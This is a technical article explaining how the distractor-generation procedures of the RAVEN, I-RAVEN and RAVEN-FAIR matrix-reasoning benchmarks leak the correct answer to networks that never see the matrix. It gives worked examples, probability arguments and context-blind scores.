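# Answer-set shortcuts in Raven-style matrix benchmarks: RAVEN, I-RAVEN, RAVEN-FAIR and PGM

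## Matrix problems and the context-blind test

Raven's Progressive Matrices are a family of non-verbal intelligence tests. Each problem shows a pattern of drawings with one piece missing, and the test-taker picks the piece that completes it from a small set of candidates. The psychologist John Raven designed the first test in the 1930s for a study of the genetic and environmental causes of intellectual disability. He needed a short test that schoolchildren and illiterate adults could take at home or in a noisy workplace. According to *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023), scores on the tests correlate highly with scores on the other common intelligence tests, and researchers have been building programs to solve the problems since the 1960s. Raven used several layouts, but machine-learning work mostly uses the 3×3 grid, with the bottom-right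 cell empty and eight candidates to fill it.

Raven's standard test has only sixty problems, far too few to train a neural network, so researchers use programs to generate the datasets. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced PGM (Procedurally Generated Matrices), with 1.2 million training problems. RAVEN followed in 2019, but networks trained on its candidate answers alone, without the matrix, could pick the correct one with accuracies from just over 70% to over 90%, as *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) reports. To fix this, two revised versions, I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR, keep RAVEN's matrices and replace the candidate answers. Both circulated from 2020 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2021.

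### A worked example

The context is the eight visible panels of the matrix, and the answer set is the eight candidates. An attribute is a property of the drawn objects that can take several values. In the problem below, each panel holds a single object in the centre, and three attributes matter: its type, its size (from 1, the smallest, to 6) and its colour, a shade of grey (from 1, the lightest, to 10).

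| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | triangle, size 1, shade 2 | square, size 2, shade 2 | pentagon, size 3, shade 2 |
| Row 2 | square, size 3, shade 9 | pentagon, size 4, shade 9 | triangle, size 5, shade 9 |
| Row 3 | pentagon, size 2, shade 6 | triangle, size 3, shade 6 | ? |

Each attribute follows its own rule. Every row contains one triangle, one square and one pentagon. Within a row, size grows by one step from each panel to the next and colour stays the same. A solver can infer all three rules from the first two rows and apply them to the last, which gives a square of size 4 and shade 6. The columns lead to the same panel, but their patterns are less regular. In each column, size rises by two steps and then falls by one, and the shades run 2, 9, 6.

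These are three of RAVEN's four kinds of rule, called distribute three, progression and constant. The fourth, arithmetic, makes the value in the third panel the sum or difference of the other two. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) includes a real RAVEN problem very similar to the example. The same three shapes recur in every row, size is constant within a row, and the third shade equals the sum of the first two.

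Whether "square, size 4, shade 6" is *the* answer depends on what counts as correct, which is less clear in Raven's own tests than it looks. Test-takers aren't told what makes a choice appropriate. Barrett and colleagues point out that a sufficiently inventive person could justify any candidate, and that in practice the right one tends to have the simplest justification. A generator program removes this ambiguity because it samples the rules first, then fills in values that obey them, then draws the panels. A candidate is correct if it is consistent with the sampled rules.

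For each attribute *a* that has a rule, let *V*(*a*) be the set of values the rule permits in the ninth panel. A candidate is correct if, for every such attribute, its value lies in *V*(*a*). In the example, *V*(type) contains only "square", *V*(size) only 4 and *V*(colour) only 6. The problem is valid if exactly one candidate in the answer set is correct.

The definition determines which candidate is correct, but not which wrong candidates appear with it. RAVEN has five types of object, six sizes and ten shades, so there are 300 different panels of this simple kind, and 299 of them are wrong. The program has to choose seven of the 299, and any regular pattern in how it chooses can show up in the answer set.

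### Distractors, noise attributes and the layout of rules

A distractor is a wrong candidate in the answer set. A square of size 5 and shade 6 would be one, since it breaks the size rule and obeys the others. Generators commonly make distractors this way, by substituting a value that violates a rule.

A noise attribute is one that varies from panel to panel in the matrix without following any rule. Suppose the objects in the example were also tilted at random angles. A tilted square of size 4 and shade 6 would be as correct as an upright one, so a generator could not make a distractor by changing the tilt alone, because the answer set would then contain two correct candidates. Rotation is a noise attribute in RAVEN's single-object problems. In its problems with several objects per panel, more attributes can be noise. Shi, Li and Xue (2024), in *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*, show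 one in which any panel with two pentagons of the right size is correct, whatever their colour, rotation or position.

The term "distractors" can be confusing here because Barrett and colleagues use it for noise attributes in the sense above, rather than for wrong answer choices. Their best network scored 62.6% with distractors and 78.3% without, but it chose among eight candidates both times. Only the random variation inside the matrix changed. *Abstract Reasoning with Distracting Features* (2019) also deals with noise attributes, and finds that accuracy falls sharply as their number grows because the rules become harder to pick out. Neither result is evidence about whether the answer can be identified from the answer set alone.

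A dataset can also have regularities in how its rules are laid out. Yang and colleagues note that all of RAVEN's rules run along rows, whereas a PGM rule may run along rows or columns. A network trained on RAVEN therefore never has to determine a rule's direction. This makes the task easier, but the regularity is in the matrix, so replacing every distractor would not remove it.

### Withholding the matrix

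Before these datasets existed, White and Zammarelli (1981) proposed in *Convergence principles* that the answer options in some common multiple-choice intelligence tests contain information about which option is correct, even without the question. They formalised three principles for deducing the answer from the options, applied them to two tests and reported a supporting experiment.

The machine-learning version of this idea is the context-blind test. The experimenter removes the eight context panels from every problem, leaving the eight candidates and the label that marks the correct one. A context-blind model is trained and tested on these reduced problems. For PGM, Barrett and colleagues trained one using ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, with only the eight candidate panels as input. Language researchers call the same method a partial-input baseline. *Misleading Failures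 of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the steps as choosing which part of the input to keep, reducing the training and test examples to that part, training a new model from scratch, and testing it.

If the answer set carries no information about which candidate is correct, no context-blind model can do better in the long run than guessing at random among the eight candidates. Chance accuracy on these datasets is therefore 1/8, or 12.5%. Let *P*(*k* | *A*) be the probability that candidate *k* is correct given the answer set *A*. The best possible strategy always picks the candidate with the highest probability, so its accuracy is the average of max *P*(*k* | *A*) over all answer sets. Because the eight probabilities sum to one, their maximum is at least 1/8, and it equals 1/8 only when all eight are the same. Any unevenness therefore raises the best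 possible accuracy above 12.5%. For example, a model that could rule out four wrong candidates in one fifth of the problems, and guessed among the remaining four there and among all eight elsewhere, would score 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 15%.

A few points above chance can matter, then, and the test sets are large enough to distinguish such small differences from luck. RAVEN's test set contains 14,000 problems. At that size, the accuracy of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so luck could not plausibly explain a score of 15%.

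The 12.5% figure assumes that the correct candidate is equally likely to be in each of the eight positions. If it isn't, a model can beat 12.5% just by favouring one position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gives an example from a Ukrainian examination for judges, which has four options per question and so a chance level of 25%. The language model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% with the question hidden, mostly because it answered "A" on 92% of the items and the correct option is A more than a quarter of the time. Its score is therefore little evidence that the content of the options leaks the answer.

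### Why the blind model needs training

With the matrix hidden, even a capable model has no grounds for preferring one of eight grey shapes unless it knows something about how the generator assembles answer sets. It learns this by seeing many sets with the correct candidate marked, and RAVEN supplies 42,000 of them for training. Feng and colleagues make the general point that people who inspect examples one by one will miss patterns that are visible only in aggregate, while a learning algorithm is built to find them.

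Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much training affects a blind test, using benchmarks of questions about images and video. They gave a language model the questions and answer options without the pictures and recorded the average probability it placed on the correct option. Before training, the model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to 25, the level of guessing on MMStar. They then trained it on four fifths of each benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. The score rose by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on VSI-Bench, a difference between the benchmarks that the blind test without training had not shown.

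Language models can answer many text multiple-choice questions from the choices alone, without task-specific training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested twelve language models on the answer choices of three benchmarks and found all of them well above chance; GPT-5 reached 55.7% on grade-school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that some of this success was legitimate. They recalled facts, eliminated false options and guessed at the missing question, and when such a guess accompanied a correct answer on the science questions, it matched the original in meaning 83% of the time. Matrix candidates offer much less to reason from. A grey square is neither true nor false, and world knowledge doesn't make size 4 more plausible than size 5. If a context-blind model does well on matrices, the natural explanation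 is that it has learned something about the generator.

### What a blind score proves

If a context-blind model reliably scores above chance once position biases are ruled out, the answer sets must carry information about the correct candidate. The score is a lower bound on how much, since a stronger network or longer training might extract more. A high score on the full problem is then no longer good evidence of reasoning about the matrix, because a model could achieve part or all of it without such reasoning.

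A high context-blind score does not prove that a model given the whole problem ignores the context. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On a standard dataset for this task, a model that received only the second sentence scored 70%, against 91% for a model that received both. They then took 600 examples from this dataset and a related one that a partial-input or simple word-counting model had got right, and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed while the part that had given away the answer stayed word for word the same. A model that relied on that part should have kept its old answers. The full-input models mostly used the context, giving the new label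 in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit and in 42% for the other.

Matrix benchmarks call for further caution because networks differ in how they process the candidates. The Wild Relation Network of Barrett and colleagues scores each candidate separately, using only the eight context panels and that candidate, and then picks the highest score. It therefore cannot detect that one candidate resembles all the rest, whereas a network that takes in all eight candidates together can. The same leaky dataset may give misleading results for one architecture and be fairly harmless for another, and the blind score alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

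A blind score at chance is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that one model, trained in one way, found no shortcut. Ovcharov removed from the judges' examination every question that one language model could reliably answer blind, until that model scored 20.4% on the remainder, below chance. A stronger model, GPT-5.6, still answered 51.5% of the remaining questions correctly with the question text hidden. The gap may be narrower for drawings, since knowledge of the law helps with these text questions, but a stronger model could likewise beat chance on a matrix benchmark where a weaker one did not.

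Even a perfect context-blind model would miss shortcuts that depend on both halves of the problem. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with a language dataset in which they planted a code word in each of two sentences, so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A model given both sentences could score perfectly without understanding either, and testing a model on one sentence would not expose the shortcut. The context-blind test also cannot detect the use of RAVEN's row-wise rules, because a context-blind network never receives a row.

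## How RAVEN's answer sets reveal the correct candidate

RAVEN, short for Relational and Analogical Visual rEasoNing, contains 70,000 problems in seven spatial layouts, with 10,000 in each. Depending on the layout, a panel holds a single object in the centre, a 2×2 grid of objects, a 3×3 grid, two objects side by side, two objects one above the other, a small object inside a large one, or a 2×2 grid inside a large object. Some grid cells may be empty. The dataset has 42,000 problems for training, 14,000 for testing and, according to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 14,000 for validation, which is used to tune the model.

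Yang and Kunda worked out from the source code how the generator works. The program describes a panel as a tree. The scene divides into one or two components, each with a layout (the number and positions of its objects) and objects that have a type, size and colour. The image grammar that produces the tree could in principle generate new arrangements at random, but the program uses seven predefined layouts. Each component has its own four rules. One governs either number or position, since rules on both would probably conflict, and the other three govern type, size and colour.

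That makes four rules in each of the three layouts with one component and eight in each of the four layouts with two. The average over the seven layouts is 44/7, or 6.29, which matches the figure Małkiński and Mańdziuk report. PGM problems average only 1.37 rules. The single-object layout always has one object in the centre, so its rule for number and position is trivial and only the three rules of the worked example remain.

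### Distractors that differ by one attribute

The program makes each distractor by copying the correct panel and changing one attribute. Yang and Kunda compare this with a 2015 generator by Wang and Su, which had fifteen attributes and could change a different one in every distractor. RAVEN has five (number, position, type, size and colour), so it must change some of them in more than one distractor, using a different value each time. In the single-object layout, only type, size and colour can change.

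For the worked example, where the correct panel is a square of size 4 and shade 6, the program might produce this answer set:

| Candidate | Type | Size | Shade | Changed attribute | Total differences from the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | 4 | 9 | shade | 11 |
| B | triangle | 4 | 6 | type | 12 |
| C | square | 2 | 6 | size | 12 |
| D | square | 4 | 3 | shade | 11 |
| E | square | 4 | 6 | none (correct) | 7 |
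| F | pentagon | 4 | 6 | type | 12 |
| G | square | 5 | 6 | size | 12 |
| H | square | 4 | 8 | shade | 11 |

Yang and Kunda say that this way of creating distractors makes the wrong answers as confusing as possible, because a solver needs every rule to be sure of the answer. Suppose a solver works out the rules from the matrix and crosses off every candidate that breaks one. If the solver misses only the type rule, B and F remain along with E, leaving three candidates to guess among. Missing the size rule also leaves three, and missing the colour rule leaves four. A solver who finds only the colour rule can cross off A, D and H and must guess among the other five. In general, if *n*ᵢ distractors change attribute *i*, a solver who misses only the rule for that attribute is left with 1 + *n*ᵢ candidates.

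Random distractors would be much easier to eliminate. Of the 299 wrong panels in the single-object layout, only 29 have the correct colour. If the program drew seven of the 299 at random, a solver could eliminate all seven using only the colour rule in about half of the problems.

### Finding the answer without the matrix

The table's columns for type, size and shade are enough to single out one candidate without the matrix. Six of the eight candidates are squares, six have size 4 and five have shade 6. Candidate E is the only one that combines these three most common values.

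This works for almost any answer set of this kind. Let *n*ᵢ again be the number of distractors that change attribute *i*, so that the *n*ᵢ add up to 7. The correct value of attribute *i* appears 8 − *n*ᵢ times, once in the correct panel and once in each distractor that changes a different attribute. Each altered value appears only once, because two distractors with the same altered value would be identical, and the eight candidates have to be distinct. The correct value is therefore the most common one unless *n*ᵢ = 7, meaning that all seven distractors change attribute *i*.

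In that exceptional case, the eight candidates have eight different values of one attribute and agree on everything else, so counting values doesn't help. In the single-object layout this can happen only with colour, because it takes seven wrong values and colour has nine, while type has four and size has five. If the program picked among the three attributes at random each time, all seven changes would fall on colour in roughly one problem in 2,000.

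Counting differences between candidates leads to the same panel. The correct candidate differs from each distractor on one attribute, so its differences add up to 7. Take a distractor that changes attribute *i*:

- It differs from the correct candidate on one attribute.
- It differs on one attribute from each of the *n*ᵢ − 1 other distractors that change attribute *i*.
- It differs on two attributes from each of the 7 − *n*ᵢ distractors that change something else.

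The total is 1 + (*n*ᵢ − 1) + 2(7 − *n*ᵢ) = 14 − *n*ᵢ, which is more than 7 unless *n*ᵢ is 7. In the table, the total is 11 or 12 for each distractor and 7 for E.

Yang and colleagues draw the structure as a graph, with a point for each candidate and a line for each change the program made. For RAVEN the graph is a star, with lines from the correct candidate in the centre to each of the seven distractors. One could also join distractors that happen to differ by a single attribute, such as the triangle B and the pentagon F. That would add five lines, but the correct candidate, E, would still be the only one with a line to all the others.

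By the same formula, if RAVEN had enough attributes for every distractor to change a different one, as in Wang and Su's generator, each distractor's total would be 13 and the correct candidate would stand out even more. The shortage of attributes therefore doesn't cause the leak, and the reuse it leads to makes the correct candidate stand out slightly less.

The arithmetic is less exact in the grid layouts, because changing the number of objects also changes which positions they fill. But each distractor is still a copy of the correct panel with one change, so the correct panel is still the one that the others resemble.

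### What context-blind networks scored

Hu et al. and Benny et al. separately reported the flaw in papers published in 2021. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list scores of 71.9% for ResNet and 94.2% for CoPINet when the networks were context-blind, meaning they never saw the question. People who saw the whole problem scored 84.4%, which is lower than the context-blind CoPINet.

*Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019), which shares several authors with RAVEN, introduced the Contrastive Perceptual Inference network (CoPINet). Its main component is a contrast module. For each candidate, the network computes features from the matrix completed with that candidate. It adds up the features for all eight candidates, uses the sum to estimate what they have in common, and subtracts this estimate from each candidate's features. The result represents how each candidate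 differs from the group. In RAVEN the correct candidate differs least, so the module computes almost exactly what the shortcut requires.

CoPINet's blind accuracy of 94.2% must come from the content of the panels, because the network can't gain anything by favouring a position. It treats the candidates as an unordered set, so shuffling them doesn't change the score each one receives.

CoPINet applies the same comparison to every candidate. The ResNet takes the panels stacked in a fixed order, as if they were the colour channels of a single image. To use the shortcut, it has to learn separately, for each of the eight positions, to recognise when the candidate there resembles the rest. This difference may be why CoPINet's blind score is more than twenty points higher.

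Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, repeated the blind test on CoPINet, which scored 95.0%. Their own network, SCL, scored 91.6% on complete RAVEN problems but only 12.2%, indistinguishable from chance, when they masked the eight context panels. SCL places each candidate in a separate copy of the matrix and scores each copy separately, so, like the Wild Relation Network, it can't detect which candidate the others resemble.

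Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey lists 94.2% for context-blind SCL on RAVEN and cites Wu and colleagues, whose paper reports 12.2%. The survey gives the same 94.2% for context-blind CoPINet, so the SCL entry is probably a copying error. With the original figure, SCL is an example of a network that can't exploit RAVEN's shortcut, rather than another that can.

A network that looks at candidates one at a time could beat chance if some panels were correct unusually often, for example if dark squares were the right answer more often than pale ones. SCL's result shows no sign that it could use such a bias. SCL is only one network, but its result and CoPINet's score together suggest that nearly all of the leaked information lies in the relations between candidates.

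Wu and colleagues describe the shortcut as predicting the label perfectly, while Mondal, Webb and Cohen (2023), in *Learning to Reason over Visual Objects*, say that it allows nearly perfect performance. "Nearly perfect" is the safer description, because in rare sets all seven distractors change the same attribute. These sets are far too rare to explain the 5% of problems that a blind CoPINet gets wrong. Most of those errors probably come from the network misreading the drawings or learning the comparison imperfectly.

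### Why hiding the matrix can raise a score

Zhang and colleagues report 53.4% accuracy for a ResNet trained on complete RAVEN problems. The context-blind ResNet scored 71.9% without the matrix, which is half of the input. CoPINet also scored higher without the matrix, but by less, with 94.2% or 95.0% compared with 91.4% on complete problems.

Seeing all sixteen panels, rather than only the eight candidates, can't lower the best accuracy a network could reach, because the network could ignore the matrix and do whatever a blind network does. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from training, which doesn't always find the best available strategy.

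A network that sees only the candidates has little to learn except the pattern that links them to the label. Adding the matrix gives it eight more panels with similar shapes and shades, which it must learn to ignore when it compares the candidates. The extra panels also give it more ways to memorise the training set, because some details of the matrix will coincide with particular answers by chance among 42,000 problems. Memorising these coincidences doesn't help on the test problems. The matrix does contain the real rules, but they are much harder to learn than the similarity between candidates, and a network may make little progress on them while the extra panels interfere with the shortcut.

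Network size can't explain the difference. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey, the blind and full versions of ResNet-18 both have about 11.5 million weights. The full version has 25,088 more, the number its first layer needs to take in eight more panels (8 panels × 64 filters × 49 weights each).

The survey also lists another research group's ResNet-18, which scored 77.2% on complete problems, higher than the blind network. The two ResNet-18 scores on complete problems are almost 24 points apart, so how researchers train the network can affect its score more than whether it is given the matrix. A ResNet therefore doesn't always do better on RAVEN without the question, but hiding the question lowers its score little or not at all, which is enough to discredit the benchmark.

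### How a demanding design produced the leak

Each distractor made by the one-change method makes elimination harder, because it breaks only one rule and a solver working from the matrix has to check every rule. But the program makes all seven distractors by altering the same panel, the correct answer. A solver can therefore ignore the matrix and compare the candidates with one another to find the panel that the others were copied from, and each added distractor makes that panel easier to identify.

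The method may also have seemed safe because it came from Wang and Su, who tested their problems on 24 people. Someone who takes a short test and never learns the correct answers has little opportunity to discover how the distractors were made, although an observant person might guess. A network can learn this from RAVEN because it trains on answer sets with the correct answer marked.

CoPINet's contrast module compares the candidates, and the blind scores suggest that this is why it helped so much on RAVEN. In a simplified version of the network, removing the module cut accuracy from 86.16% to 20.75%. Zhang and colleagues were alert to shortcuts, and had made CoPINet indifferent to the order of the candidates partly to stop it from memorising positions. But they took the result as evidence about reasoning, concluding that an explicit contrasting mechanism is "arguably a crucial factor in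 machines' reasoning ability". The explanation based on comparing candidates is simpler, and it fits their own results on PGM, whose answer sets come from a different program. Removing the module lowered accuracy on PGM by only about nine points, from 51.04% to 42.10%.

Yang and Kunda see a trade-off in writing any multiple-choice problem. Wrong answers must share features with the correct one and with the matrix, or they will be too easy to dismiss, but some of that similarity is likely to help a solver that sees only the answers. They therefore consider a context-blind score slightly above chance acceptable, and leave the balance to the writer's judgement.

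The trade-off is real, but it doesn't explain a blind score of 95%. To make every rule necessary, an answer set needs only one distractor per rule that breaks that rule and no other. In the worked example, that takes three of the seven distractors. The program could have generated the other four differently, but it made them slight variants of the correct panel too.

Yang and Kunda describe IMak, a generator for human tests that had already avoided this shortcut. Blum and Holling released it in 2018, the year before RAVEN. For a problem with three rules, IMak takes two values for each of the three attributes and uses all eight combinations as candidates. Each value appears four times, so no value is more common than its alternative. A solver who misses one rule still can't settle on an answer, because two candidates fit the other two rules. RAVEN's method would usually leave that solver with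 three or four candidates, which makes guessing harder, but it does so by making the correct panel the one that all the others resemble.

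## How I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR rebuild the answer set

RAVEN's answer sets can reveal the correct answer because the program makes all seven distractors by altering the correct panel. I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR make some distractors by altering other distractors instead. I-RAVEN, which Wu and colleagues call Balanced-RAVEN, follows a fixed plan for these alterations. RAVEN-FAIR picks the candidate to alter at random, so its answer sets still partly reveal the correct answer.

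### The attribute bisection tree

Hu and colleagues introduced I-RAVEN, which generates each answer set with a procedure called the attribute bisection tree. The procedure starts with the correct panel. At each of three levels, it picks an attribute it has not yet used and a new value for that attribute. It keeps every existing panel and adds a copy of each with the new value. This doubles the number of panels at each level, giving eight candidates.

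For the worked example, where the correct panel is a square of size 4 and shade 6, the tree might grow like this ("4/6" means size 4, shade 6):

| Level | Change | Panels after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | square 4/6 |
| 1 | type: square to triangle | square 4/6, triangle 4/6 |
| 2 | size: 4 to 2 | square 4/6, triangle 4/6, square 2/6, triangle 2/6 |
| 3 | shade: 6 to 9 | the four above, plus square 4/9, triangle 4/9, square 2/9, triangle 2/9 |

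Yang and Kunda describe the same result without the tree. The program picks three of RAVEN's five attributes and one new value for each, then uses all 2³ = 8 combinations of old and new values as the answer choices, much as IMak does for problems with three rules. In the single-object layout, only type, size and colour can change, so the program always uses those three.

Every branch at a given level of the tree must get the same new value. Suppose the program drew a separate value for each copy. At the second level it might give the square size 2 and the triangle size 5, and at the third it might use four different new shades. Size 4 would then appear four times and each wrong size twice, while shade 6 would appear four times and each wrong shade once. A solver who never saw the matrix could pick size 4 and shade 6 by counting and would have to guess only the type, for an accuracy of 50%.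 *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* (Benny, Pekar and Wolf, 2020) describes I-RAVEN's program as sampling the three changes in advance and then combining them, which avoids this problem.

Mondal and colleagues also used the procedure outside RAVEN, for the answer choices of CLEVR-Matrices, a set of 60,000 matrix problems with realistically rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders.

### Why comparing the candidates doesn't help

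The eight candidates are like the corners of a cube. Each direction stands for one attribute, and an edge joins two candidates that differ only in that attribute. Every candidate has three edges, whereas in RAVEN's star-shaped sets, edges join the correct panel to all seven distractors.

The two strategies that work on RAVEN both fail here. Counting values doesn't help because each value appears four times, as in IMak's sets. Adding up differences doesn't help either, because the total is the same for the correct panel and every distractor. Each candidate differs from three others on one attribute, from three on two attributes, and from one on all three, which gives 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 12.

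A more general argument rules out every other strategy based on comparison. Swapping the two shades throughout the example, so that each 6 becomes a 9 and each 9 a 6, gives the same set of eight panels, but the correct panel has traded places with the square of size 4 and shade 9. With similar swaps of type and size, any candidate can take the correct panel's place. A strategy that uses only which candidates share a value, and not what the values are, therefore cannot distinguish between the eight candidates and will be right 12.5% of the time.

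### RAVEN-FAIR's random tree

RAVEN-FAIR's program also begins with an answer set that holds only the correct panel. It then repeats three steps until there are eight candidates:

1. Pick one of the existing candidates at random.
2. Copy it and change one attribute.
3. Check the new panel against the matrix, and add it to the set only if it is not a correct answer.

The check is necessary because one change can undo another. If the program turned a square into a triangle and later turned a copy of the triangle back into a square, it would recreate the correct panel.

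Benny and colleagues explain the aim by asking when and where the Declaration of the Rights of Man was published. The answer is August 1789, in France. If each wrong option changes only the month, only the year or only the country, then August, 1789 and France are the majority values, and the answer can be found without knowing any history. They prefer a set in which the wrong options are November 1789 in France, November 1784 in France and November 1784 in Italy. November is now the most common month, so someone who picks the majority values will miss the answer.

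The same thing can happen in the worked example:

| Candidate | Panel | Made from | Change | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | square 4/6 | – | – | 2 |
| 1 | square 5/6 | correct | size | 3 |
| 2 | square 5/9 | 1 | shade | 2 |
| 3 | pentagon 5/6 | 1 | type | 2 |
| 4 | triangle 4/6 | correct | type | 2 |
| 5 | circle 5/9 | 2 | type | 1 |
| 6 | pentagon 2/6 | 3 | size | 1 |
| 7 | triangle 4/3 | 4 | shade | 1 |

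Here two candidates are neighbours if the program made one from the other. Distractor 1 has the most common values (square, size 5 and shade 6) and the most neighbours, so both strategies that work on RAVEN would give a wrong answer.

The correct panel is in the answer set from the start, so it has the most chances to be copied. When the set holds *k* candidates, the program has a 1/*k* chance of altering the correct panel next. Over many problems, the correct panel therefore averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.59, neighbours. The first distractor also averages 2.59, because it starts with the correct panel as a neighbour and has the same chances from then on. The average drops to 2.09 for the second distractor and keeps falling until the last, which always has exactly one neighbour.

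So a blind solver can gain some accuracy by favouring well-connected candidates, but it can't distinguish the correct panel from the first distractor. The program is as likely to build any given tree as the same tree with those two panels swapped. Even if it happened to build RAVEN's star shape, the central panel would be correct only half the time.

An ideal solver that could see the whole tree would guess the most central candidate, meaning one from which no branch contains more than half of the eight candidates. For each *j* from 4 to 7, the chance that some branch leaving the correct panel contains exactly *j* distractors is 1/*j*. The correct panel is therefore the only central candidate with probability 1 − (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7), or 24%. With probability 1/4 it ties with a neighbour, and the solver picks correctly half the time. The ideal accuracy is therefore 24% + 12.5%, or about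 37%.

A real solver would do somewhat worse, because it sees only the panels and has to reconstruct the tree from them. If the program makes two new panels by changing the type of an existing one, all three differ from each other only in type, and the solver can't tell which came first. Still, the ceiling is well above 12.5%.

### CoPINet's 14.2% on I-RAVEN

Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey lists context-blind scores on I-RAVEN of 12.2% for a ResNet, 12.2% for SCL and 14.2% for CoPINet. The SCL figure is doubtful because it is exactly what Wu and colleagues report for the original RAVEN, and the survey may have put their result in the wrong column. Even if correct, it would be weak evidence about whether a model can find the answer by comparing the candidates, because SCL scores each one separately.

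On 14,000 test problems, guessing has a standard error of √(0.125 × 0.875 / 14,000), or 0.28 percentage points. The ResNet's 12.2% is about one standard error below chance, which is consistent with guessing. CoPINet's 14.2% is six standard errors above chance. It got about 1,990 answers right, compared with the 1,750 expected from guessing, and a gap that large is not plausibly due to luck.

Choosing the best of several training runs wouldn't explain the above-chance score either. Wu and colleagues train each network five times and choose a run using the validation problems, which doesn't inflate the test score. Even if someone had chosen by test score, the highest-scoring of a hundred guessing models would typically reach only 13.2%. The score would be less remarkable on a much smaller test, such as the 2,000 test problems of a single layout, where it would be 2.3 standard errors above chance.

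If the score covers the full test set, I-RAVEN's answer sets probably still leak a little information about the correct answer. CoPINet ignores the order of the candidates, so an uneven spread of correct answers over the eight positions can't explain the score.

The grid layouts could be one source. When the program changes the number of objects in a panel, it also has to place them. If it makes this change at the last level of the tree, it alters four panels and might arrange the objects differently in each. The four candidates with the correct number would then share one arrangement and the other four would not, so a network could rule out those without the shared arrangement and guess among the rest. If this happened in about 14% of problems and the others were perfectly balanced, the blind score would be 14.2%.

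Noise attributes could have a similar effect. Kwiatkowski and Krawiec (2023) point out in *Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition* that RAVEN draws rotation angles at random when it generates a panel. If the program drew new angles for altered copies but kept the old ones in unaltered copies, the angles would show which panels were altered. Both explanations are conjectures about the program.

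### Leaks through the values themselves

A third possibility doesn't depend on any irregularity in the cube. The symmetry argument covers only strategies that ignore what the values are. If an answer set contains four squares and four triangles, a network can't tell which type is correct by comparing them. But if triangles are correct more often than squares across the dataset, it can learn to choose triangles.

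Let *p*(*v*) be the probability that *v* is the correct value of an attribute, and let *q*(*w* | *v*) be the probability that the program then picks *w* as the new value. When a solver sees both *v* and *w* in the answer set, the probability that *v* is correct is

*p*(*v*) *q*(*w* | *v*) / [*p*(*v*) *q*(*w* | *v*) + *p*(*w*) *q*(*v* | *w*)].

This equals one half for every pair only if *p*(*v*) *q*(*w* | *v*) = *p*(*w*) *q*(*v* | *w*), meaning the program is as likely to start from *v* and add *w* as to start from *w* and add *v*. If it picks the new value from the others with equal probability, this condition holds only when every value is correct equally often.

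The rules can easily upset that balance. Suppose that sizes run from 1 to 6 and always follow a progression of one or two steps, up or down. The program picks one of these four progressions with equal probability, then picks evenly among the starting sizes that keep the row within range. A row that rises by one step ends at size 3, 4, 5 or 6, and a row that rises by two ends at 5 or 6. A row that falls by one ends at 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a row that falls by two ends at 1 or 2. Sizes 1, 2, 5 and 6 are therefore each correct with probability 3/16, and sizes 3 and 4 each with probability 1/8.

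A solver that always picks the more frequent of the two sizes in the answer set will then be right about size 55% of the time. If type and colour are balanced, its accuracy on whole problems is 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 13.75%. If colour is as unbalanced as size, the figure is 15.1%. CoPINet's 14.2% lies between the two, so an imbalance of this kind would be large enough to explain it. But RAVEN mixes progressions with three other kinds of rule, so the real imbalance may be smaller or larger than in this example.

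Benny and colleagues replaced RAVEN's distractors with random panels in the same layout, which leaves a blind network little to learn from except differences in how often values occur. Their blind ResNet scored 13.1%, so the leak through values seems small, at least for that network and that way of drawing random panels.

### RAVEN-FAIR's 17.2%

The same ResNet scored 17.24% on RAVEN-FAIR without the matrix. This is seventeen standard errors above chance, so the answer sets do leak information about the correct answer. Benny and colleagues consider the score acceptable because it is only slightly above chance and the network did about as well on PGM. Random distractors gave only 13.1%, so most of the excess over chance probably comes from the way RAVEN-FAIR builds its tree. The ideal solver scored 37%, so the network used only a small part of the information the tree leaks.

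Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN over RAVEN-FAIR because, they say, the same blind ResNet scores 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR and 12.5% on I-RAVEN. They cite Benny and colleagues for the comparison, but that paper doesn't test I-RAVEN. The survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk lists an I-RAVEN score of 12.2% from a different ResNet, which also scored lower on the original RAVEN (71.9%, against 80.2% for Benny and colleagues' network). Some of the gap between 12.2% and 17.2% may therefore be due to the different networks. A blind CoPINet trained on both datasets would be a fairer test, but Yang and Kunda report only that blind scores on the two revised datasets fell below 20%. The recommendation is still sound, because I-RAVEN's cube removes a leak that RAVEN-FAIR's random tree doesn't.

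Yang and Kunda describe RAVEN-FAIR as "context-blind valid at the item level, but not at the dataset level". They say a solver who sees only the answer choices for one problem would do about equally well on I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR. Over many problems, however, the solver could work out how RAVEN-FAIR builds its answer sets and start to favour the central candidate.

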